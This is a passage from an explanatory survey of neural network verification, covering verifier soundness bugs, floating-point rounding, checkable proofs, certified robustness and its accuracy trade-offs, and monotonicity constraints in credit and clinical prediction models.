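The organisers changed the rules in 2026 to prevent this. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample must now lie exactly within the input region, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points. Under these rules, α,β-CROWN and CORA each had one incorrect result, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955.

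The competition can only expose a false proof if someone finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain known counterexamples. For each one, they picked a random input near the edge of a region and trained the network to mislabel it while resisting attacks elsewhere in the region. They then ran strong attacks on the networks and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks missed, which left 206 in 26 small networks. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network labelled correctly, while the regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

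A verifier that reports a proof for one of these regions must have a bug. Zhou and colleagues found such bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, though only on a few of the networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks, which contain layers that average small patches of an image. Both tools relied on a library that assumed the patches never overlap, a bug its developers have since fixed. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that their results are correct if they share code.

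Marabou reported proofs of 90% of the false properties on one vision transformer and all of them on another. In the 2023 competition, it had reported proofs for every query in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool could produce a counterexample. Those results later turned out to be unsound.

### Real numbers and floating-point code

Even a verifier with no bugs usually proves something about an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example in 64-bit arithmetic where, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. They prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still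 be wrong about the deployed code.

Researchers have known about this gap since at least 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presented a way to find inputs that expose false proofs from two verifiers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much the gap matters for certifiers that use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast an output can change. For example, if the winning label leads by 2 points, and its lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.5.

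Murray tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a formal proof of its own correctness. It still gave false certificates for three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii people normally use for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no false certificates for any test image.

The result was different when Murray changed a network to make its rounding errors large. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and changed the next layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors remain. The network still classified 98.33% of handwritten digits correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. Rounding therefore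 seems to be a minor problem for ordinary networks of this kind, but a serious one if the network's supplier might be hostile.

Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input in the region, and subtracts that amount from the winning label's lead before applying the usual test. The correction had little effect on four of five image classifiers. On the fifth, it reduced the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified from 36.0% to 27.5%. He checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certificates are issued by a separate Python program that has no such proof. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum all assume real arithmetic.

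Another option is to analyse the network's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. Without an added model of the mathematical library, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms. The largest networks in this benchmark have about 170,000 parameters.

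Smoothing avoids part of this problem because its theorem holds for any function f, including the one the code computes with rounding. But the theorem assumes exactly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### Proofs that another program can check

A user doesn't need to trust a large verifier if it outputs a proof that a small, separate program can check. For linear conditions, the proof can be a list of multipliers known as a Farkas certificate.

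The small network from the previous section shows how this works. In its original box, both ReLUs are active, so f = 2x₂, and the property is f > 0.1. A counterexample would have to satisfy 2x₂ ≤ 0.1. The box also requires x₂ ≥ 0.1, which we can write as −x₂ ≤ −0.1. Multiply the first inequality by 1 and the second by 2, then add them:

2x₂ − 2x₂ ≤ 0.1 − 0.2, or 0 ≤ −0.1

This is impossible, so no counterexample exists. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 2). *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) requires a checker to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the remaining number on the right is below zero. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores them as exact fractions, so checking them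 introduces no rounding errors.

If the verifier splits the problem into cases, the proof needs a certificate for each case, and the checker must confirm that the cases cover the whole region. Such proofs can become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier learned but did not need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

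Many verifiers also save time by replacing the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. Proof-producing tools have not supported this step. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2026) propose a proof in two parts, one showing that the simpler network has the property and one showing that its possible outputs include all those of the original. They describe the work as preliminary.

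Checkable proofs are not yet standard, and the competition's organisers call them a long-term goal in both their 2025 and 2026 reports. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) leaves it to future work to bring verifiers' proofs into general proof assistants, where engineers could combine them with proofs about the rest of a system. A checked proof would rule out bugs like those SoundnessBench exposed, but if it treats the network's calculations as exact, it still won't account for floating-point rounding.

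### How far each method reaches

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly within the radius. In the table of results, "per value" means that each number in the image can change by up to the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Distance" means that the stated amount is the limit on the straight-line length of the whole change.

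| Method | Images | Allowed change | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 60–66% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Complete verification | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 35% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Complete verification | TinyImageNet | 1/255 per value | 28% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Lipschitz bound with rounding | CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.141 | 28% | Murray |
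| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | Distance 0.5 | 49% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | Distance 1 | 37% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | Distance 3 | 12% | Cohen and colleagues |

The two kinds of radius are not directly comparable. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.43. A certificate for that distance would cover all such changes, and also a change of about 111 brightness levels to a single value.

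Training for larger radii also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of 2/255 labelled about 84% of these images correctly, compared with 57% for those trained for 8/255.

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) now certifies ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters without sampling. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If ten layers each have a constant of 2, this bound is 1,024, which is usually far too loose to certify anything useful. LipNeXt keeps every layer's constant at 1, so the product stays at 1 however many layers the network has. Most earlier networks of this type had 32 million parameters or fewer.

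A very large network can have a deterministic certificate, but only if its designers build it for that purpose. Smoothing works with any existing classifier, though it requires repeated runs and leaves a small chance of error. Complete verifiers can also check properties other than robustness, but they still time out on some image classifiers much smaller than LipNeXt.

All these methods certify only the property they are given. Like an estimator that always predicts 500 hours, a network that labels every photograph "cat" passes every robustness check, and smoothing would certify it at the maximum radius of 3.8σ. Neither a proof nor any number of samples can show whether the label ought to stay the same throughout the region.

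## Is robustness around an example always a correct requirement?

Local robustness belongs in a partial specification only if the intended function gives every input in the region the same label. If the radius is large enough, the region around a handwritten 3 contains images that anyone would read as a 5.

A network that is robust around an example assigns the same label to every input in the region. If the intended function assigns two or more labels there, a proof of robustness also proves that the network mislabels some input in the region.

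### Two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network answer wrongly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Both start from an input x that the network f labels correctly, and change it by at most ε to get a new input x*. The definitions also use an oracle O, which is any means of finding the right label (for images, usually a group of people).

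- In a sensitivity example, the network's label changes, so f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that a change of at most ε leaves the right label as it was.
- In an invariance example, the network's label stays the same, so f(x*) = f(x), but the right label changes to another class, so O(x*) ≠ O(x).

A robustness proof rules out sensitivity examples within the radius. If the region contains an image whose correct label is different, the proof also guarantees that the image is an invariance example.

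The idea of invariance examples comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, who put no limit on how much the image could change. They built an image classifier that can be run backwards. Its last layer contains the class scores, which determine the label, and many other numbers that don't affect it. They combined the scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the picture's content changed completely. A step-by-step search produced images of the same kind for ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot be run backwards.

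Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the training labels but not for using all the relevant evidence. If stripes are enough to identify every zebra in the training set, training does little to make the network use the animal's shape as well.

Without a size limit, however, any ordinary mistake counts as an invariance example. If a network classifies a 3 as an 8, that 3 is a heavily altered version of every 8. Tramèr and colleagues therefore added the limit ε, which also makes their examples directly relevant to robustness certificates. Jacobsen (2019) had already found such examples within the usual kind of region in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and reported that networks trained for robustness were more vulnerable to them than ordinary networks.

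### A correct proof of a wrong requirement

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 1. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii.

To alter a digit, their program took training images of a different digit and rotated, shifted and resized them to find one that lined up well with the original. It then changed the value of each pixel in the original by at most ε to bring it closer to that image. A second version changed only a few pixels, about 26 on average in the successful cases, but could change them by any amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limits.

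Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| Program, up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% |
| By hand, up to 0.3 per pixel | 26% |
| Program, up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% |
| By hand, up to 0.4 per pixel | 88% |
| Program, a few pixels by any amount | 55% |

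One of the networks they tested had a certificate proving that it labels at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the certificate. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them. (The paper's introduction gives 60%, but the detailed results give 63%, which is consistent with people having relabelled 37% of the images.) On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about as good as guessing among ten digits.

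The 50 digits were chosen at random, and for 88% of them a person could find a different digit within 0.4. At that radius, the robustness requirement was therefore false for most of the test set. The 12% is not an estimate of how often the network would fail in normal use, since someone made those images specifically to change the label.

Requiring robustness within a radius of 0.5 would be absurd. Every pixel brightness from 0 to 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the region around every digit contains the same plain grey image. A network that was robust around every digit would have to give them all the same label.

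Robust networks also did worse than an ordinary one on the altered images. When the program altered an image by up to 0.4 and people gave it a new label, the ordinary network agreed with that label 51% of the time, and five robust networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. This comparison uses only a few dozen images, and some of the networks were not designed for that radius. But the ordinary network also agreed with people most often on the other two sets of program-made images, and when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks for increasingly large radii, agreement with people fell.

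The usual tests missed the problem because MNIST contains almost no images of this kind. Its digits are centred, straightened and clean, which makes some irrelevant features look useful. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half predicts an 8 fairly well in this collection, even under changes of up to 0.4. A network can use such features to score well on robustness tests while ignoring the strokes that distinguish the digits. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained this way for large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

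### Could a better distance fix the requirement?

One problem is that the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two images look. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple moves the image a straight-line distance of 19, but random noise of the same length is barely visible. A robustness requirement with a radius below 19 therefore doesn't cover some harmless noise, while one with a radius of 19 or more requires the network to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

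A better distance would put every image closer to all the images that share its label than to any image that doesn't. In symbols, a distance is aligned with the oracle if

O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x) together imply dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

for all images x, x₁ and x₂. Otherwise it is misaligned. Lemma 4 of the paper states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof turns each one into the other:

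- Given an aligned distance, keep one labelled example of each class. To classify a new image, find the closest example and copy its label. The example from the right class is always the closest, so the answer is always correct.
- Given a perfect classifier, let the distance between two images be 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. This distance is aligned.

So nobody can write an exact robustness requirement, one that covers every harmless change and no harmful one, without first solving the classification problem.

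A partial specification, however, only has to be true, not exact. The lemma does not rule out a true requirement with a small radius, but a small radius leaves out many harmless changes, so more wrong functions satisfy the requirement. It is also hard to know how small the radius must be. The limit for an image x is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different right label. That size varies from image to image and depends on the intended function, but researchers usually choose one radius for a whole dataset.

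### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Around 2018 to 2020, researchers disagreed about whether the loss of accuracy that comes with robust training was inevitable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which it is. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise.
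- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of many predicts it well. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift that mean to −0.03y, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

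Other classifiers can't escape the problem. After the attack, a +1 example whose strong feature is correct looks just like an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature is misleading. Examples with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier that is 99% accurate can mislabel at most a fifth of them, so it can correctly label at most a fifth of the attacked examples that look like them. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if a classifier has accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered examples and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then

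accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

A classifier that is 96% accurate without the attack can be at most 76% accurate under it. One that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

More data would not resolve this conflict, because it comes from the distribution itself. This is another case in which the correct label changes within the region. Some points within 0.06 of a typical example are far more likely to have the opposite label, and a robust classifier has to misclassify them.

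Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image sets are not like this. They measured the smallest distance between any two training images from different classes, where distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Images | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
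| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the radius, so the regions around images from different classes do not overlap.

They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated in this way. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

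Nobody can build this classifier directly, because it needs every possible image in each class. But Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods, and their experiments support this. They used adversarial training, which alters each training image to increase the network's error as much as possible before the network learns from it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network scored about 93% on attacked training images but only 43.5% on attacked test images, so its robustness did not carry over to new images. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training, raised another method's accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses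 the amount of training data.

This reply is weak because it considers only distances between images in the dataset. For MNIST, regions of radius 0.3 never overlap, since 0.3 is less than half of 0.737. Yet people gave a new label to 26% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand within that radius. A network could therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on the dataset and still misclassify images that people can read.

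### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from the public ranking RobustBench with ordinary networks. For each category, the table gives the network with the highest accuracy under a standard combination of four attack methods. "Per value" and "distance" mean the same as in the earlier table of certified accuracy.

| Images | Allowed change | Robust network, unaltered images | Robust network, under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
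|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible. The last column also exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the category. The gap has been shrinking on ImageNet. The average robust network's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary network improved by 3.5 points.

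Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss a harmful change. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and it is still much lower than accuracy under attack. In the trial that Ladner and colleagues report, certified accuracy was only 35% for changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change have narrowed this gap over ten years. But in the main comparison by Hu and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 108/255 (about 0.42) is 49.0%, achieved by a 2022 network that correctly labels 71.6% of unaltered images. On Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet, a 2025 network, correctly labels 41.2% of unaltered images, and its certified accuracy is 29.0% at the smallest radius tested and 12.1% at the largest.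 LipNeXt improves on these Tiny-ImageNet results.

### How much of the conflict is inherent?

Some conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in any problem where classes touch. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each input's correct label is its sign. A classifier that returns the sign is always right on unaltered inputs. But one input in ten is within 0.1 of zero, and therefore within 0.1 of inputs with the opposite label. No classifier can return an input's correct label everywhere within that radius for more than 90% of inputs, however much data it learns from.

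Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend this argument to overlapping classes. A robustness requirement in effect spreads each example's label over its surroundings, and where those labels conflict, the lowest error any classifier can achieve rises. Zhang and Sun estimate a ceiling of 67.49% certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, compared with the 62.84% that researchers had reached by 2023. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on estimating the distribution of images in 3,072 dimensions from a limited sample. They also note that certified accuracy as usually measured can exceed the ceiling, because it is calculated without checking the correct labels of neighbouring images.

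Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network on 500 million images, most of them computer-generated, and it reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and judged that 727 of them no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, most of the human raters chose the same label as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed another class. The rest had become too ambiguous to recognise.

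Of the 26.3 points that the network lost, about 7.3 came from a wrong requirement and 19.0 from the network. This division is rough because there were few raters and some of the images may have been unclear before the attack. The attack was also designed to find the network's mistakes, so nobody searched for label changes around the other 7,371 images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data to predict how accurate the method could become. The predicted accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. People would score about 90.5%, assuming that they correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. The two estimates are independent enough to suggest that the last 10 points are unattainable at this radius because the requirement itself is wrong. The gap from 74% to 90% comes from data, training methods and computing power,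 but the researchers estimate that closing it with their methods would take 25,000 GPUs about 3,000 years.

It is harder to say how much of the lost accuracy on unaltered images is avoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved their result for an artificial distribution, and the shrinking gap on ImageNet suggests that better training can recover at least part of the loss.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark the images that attacks can make invalid, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. Engineers could correct a specification in a similar way, by looking at altered images and reducing the radius wherever the right label changes. But people can look at only a few of the images in a region. They may find one that shows the robustness requirement is wrong, but they can't prove that the requirement is correct, even when a verifier can prove that the network satisfies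 it.

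## What do monotonicity constraints from credit and clinical experts establish?

Engineers can require robustness without knowing much about the task, because they only have to choose a radius. Monotonicity takes more knowledge, since someone has to decide which input features should raise the output and which should lower it. In lending and medicine, experts can do this.

A lender expects the predicted risk of default to rise with an applicant's debts and fall with income, all else equal. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) imposes five such constraints on a loan-default model, one each for bankruptcies, debt relative to income, credit score, length of employment and income. One motive for these constraints is fairness, and *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an unfair credit score that penalises people for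 paying their bills sooner.

Doctors also expect some features to move a prediction in a fixed direction. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, surveyed clinicians about which features should do this for predicted survival in prostate cancer. A neural network and a boosted-tree model trained on the same patients both broke the rule that predicted survival should never improve as the cancer stage gets worse. Predicted survival also varied with stage differently in the two models, so the data alone did not determine the relationship.

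### How to make a model monotone

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to make every weight in the network non-negative. Each layer's output then never falls when its inputs rise, so the whole network is monotone. If a feature should lower the output, we reverse its sign first. But as Liu and colleagues note, a ReLU network of this kind is always convex, so its slope can never decrease as an input rises. Many risks level off instead. For example, a borrower's first missed payment usually raises a lender's estimate of risk more than the tenth does.

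A function that levels off needs negative weights, and they can cancel in pairs. For example,

min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

multiplies x by −1 twice, so it never falls as x rises, but it stops rising at 1. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four ReLU layers with only non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gets a similar result with maxima and minima, which also preserve order.

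Lattice networks use tables instead. A lattice stores output values at the corners of a grid and interpolates between them, so it is monotone if neighbouring entries are in the right order. Even with two values per feature, a lattice over 20 features would need about a million entries, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

Banks often use boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), the libraries XGBoost and LightGBM enforce monotonicity by restricting how each tree may split the data and by limiting the values on either side of a split. All these designs guarantee monotonicity for every input.

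A training penalty is more flexible but guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues add this term to the training error:

λ · average of max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is positive only where the output falls as xᵢ rises. They estimate the average from 1,024 random inputs at each training step, so the network can still break the rule at inputs that the samples miss.

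Plotting the output against one feature at a time may not reveal violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network with a monotonicity penalty on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. For one defendant, the plots for all four constrained features looked monotone. But an imaginary defendant who had the same number or fewer offences of each type, and was otherwise identical, got a higher risk score. The plots didn't show this because each one varied only a single feature.

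After training with the penalty, Liu and colleagues therefore try to prove that the network is monotone by searching for the smallest slope anywhere in the input region. If that slope is at least zero, the network is monotone. Otherwise they make λ ten times larger and train again.

The small network from the earlier sections shows how the proof works:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The slope of f in x₁ is z₁ − z₂, where each z is 1 if that neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If both inputs are positive, the first neuron is always active, so the slope is 1 − z₂, which is never negative. This proves that f is monotone in x₁ over the whole region, although two of its weights are negative. If the inputs can go down to −1, the proof fails because f is no longer monotone in x₁. For example, when x₂ is −0.5, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.4 lowers f from −0.5 to −0.9.

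For larger networks, a standard optimisation program searches over the z values by branch and bound. This took less than four seconds for two-layer networks with 100 neurons in the first layer. A general verifier would compare two copies of the network, which this method avoids. For deep networks, Liu and colleagues prove that each pair of layers is monotone. This is sufficient for the whole network to be monotone but stricter than necessary, since applying one decreasing function after another gives an increasing one.

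Two other papers combine training and proof differently. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) also starts with a training penalty, then tries to certify the network with the LipVor algorithm. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) presents COMET, which searches for violations and can guarantee monotone predictions from any ReLU network when the network is used.

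### What the constraint costs in accuracy

If the intended function is monotone and there is plenty of data, the constraint should barely reduce accuracy, because the best model already satisfies it. Koklev tested this with boosted trees on five public credit datasets. He measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. He also reversed the constraints to see how much AUC is lost when the direction is wrong. The table gives his results for XGBoost, with each loss as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC.

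| Data | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss, expected direction | Loss, reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

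The German figures are uncertain because the test set has only 300 cases. On the two largest datasets, imposing the expected directions barely reduced performance, while imposing the reversed ones reduced it a lot. This is good evidence that the experts were right about those features.

The Polish result is harder to interpret. The constraints also made predicted probabilities about 13% worse by the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for so little data. But some of the directions may be wrong, and the small difference in results between the expected and reversed directions gives little reason to trust them.

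### Constraints that compare two features

Experts can also say which of two features should matter more. A payment missed last month should count more heavily than one missed three years ago. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, write this as

f(r, p + c) ≤ f(r + c, p)

where r is the number of recent late payments, p is the number of past ones, c is any positive number, and the other features stay fixed. In words, adding c recent late payments raises the risk at least as much as adding c old ones.

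Chen and Ye require a recent late payment to count more than an old one only when the person has equal numbers of each, which they call weak pairwise monotonicity. If someone already has many recent late payments, one more may matter less than a first old one. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires one kind of late payment to count more than another regardless of how many of each the person has. Chen and Ye apply it to severity, so a payment more than 90 days late should always count more than one 60 to 89 days late, which should count more than one 30 to 59 days late.

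They show why the weak version isn't enough when late payments differ in severity. One of their models satisfied it and gave a risk score of 3.9 to a borrower with one late payment in each of three severity categories. A borrower with none in the mildest category, two in the middle one and one in the worst got 3.4. The first borrower could therefore lower their risk score by leaving the mildest debt unpaid for another month. A model trained to satisfy the strong version scored the two borrowers 3.1 and 3.2, which is the right order. All the models they compared had AUCs between 79.5% and 80.2%, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. Their method relies on a penalty, and they could not certify the result.

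Some of these constraints are about what a lender should do, regardless of the data. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) argues that lenders should count recent late payments more heavily than older ones, even if the older ones better predict default, because people deserve a chance to improve. If so, the intended function is not simply the probability of default, and repayment data could not show that the constraint is wrong.

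### How much monotonicity adds to known cases

Suppose we know the correct scores of two applicants, a and b, and a new applicant x ranks between them on every feature. If the intended function g is monotone,

g(a) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(b)

A monotonicity constraint, unlike a robustness requirement, can use known cases to limit the possible outputs for distant ones. If x lies between a and b in the constraint's ordering, and a has a 4% risk of default and b has 6%, then x's risk must be between 4% and 6%.

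The difficulty is finding such an a and b. Two applicants are comparable only if one of them ranks at least as high on every feature. Suppose there are d independent features without ties. The chance that the first applicant ranks higher on all of them is (1/2)ᵈ, and the same is true of the second, so the chance that the two are comparable is

2 · (1/2)ᵈ = 2^(1−d)

If the features are independent, the chance that one of two random applicants ranks above the other on every feature is 50% for two features, 0.2% for ten, and about two in a million for 20. With 20 features and 100,000 known applicants, a new applicant would on average rank above only 0.1 of them on every feature. For almost every new applicant, the known cases would set neither a lower nor an upper limit on the score.

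Real features are correlated: people with high incomes, for example, tend to have good credit scores. Many applicants also tie at zero late payments. For both reasons, more pairs are comparable than the formula predicts. But the formula also assumes that every feature has a constraint. If a feature has none, two applicants must have exactly the same value for it to be comparable. In Koklev's Lending Club data, five of the eight features have no constraint.

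Constraints between features make somewhat more pairs of inputs comparable. For two independent features on the same scale, strong pairwise monotonicity raises the share of comparable pairs from one half to three quarters, because a large enough advantage on the more important feature outweighs a disadvantage on the other.

Lenders also rarely know a correct score, because they record whether a past applicant repaid, not how likely that applicant was to repay. Even a comparable case therefore gives only weak evidence about the limits.

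### When experts and data disagree

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known conflict between expert knowledge and data. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned from the data that asthma lowers the risk of death.

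The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights they could read and correct. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network but didn't know how to find out what else the network had learned.

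Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients from the same project to train a more accurate model that people can still inspect. This model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early, aggressive treatment explains this too.

The disagreement arises because the intended function could be either of two probabilities. The data reflect the probability that a patient dies given the care hospitals normally provide, while the admission decision depends on the probability that the patient dies if sent home. "Asthma never lowers the risk" is true only of the second. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) accordingly describes the uncorrected model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose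 treatment.

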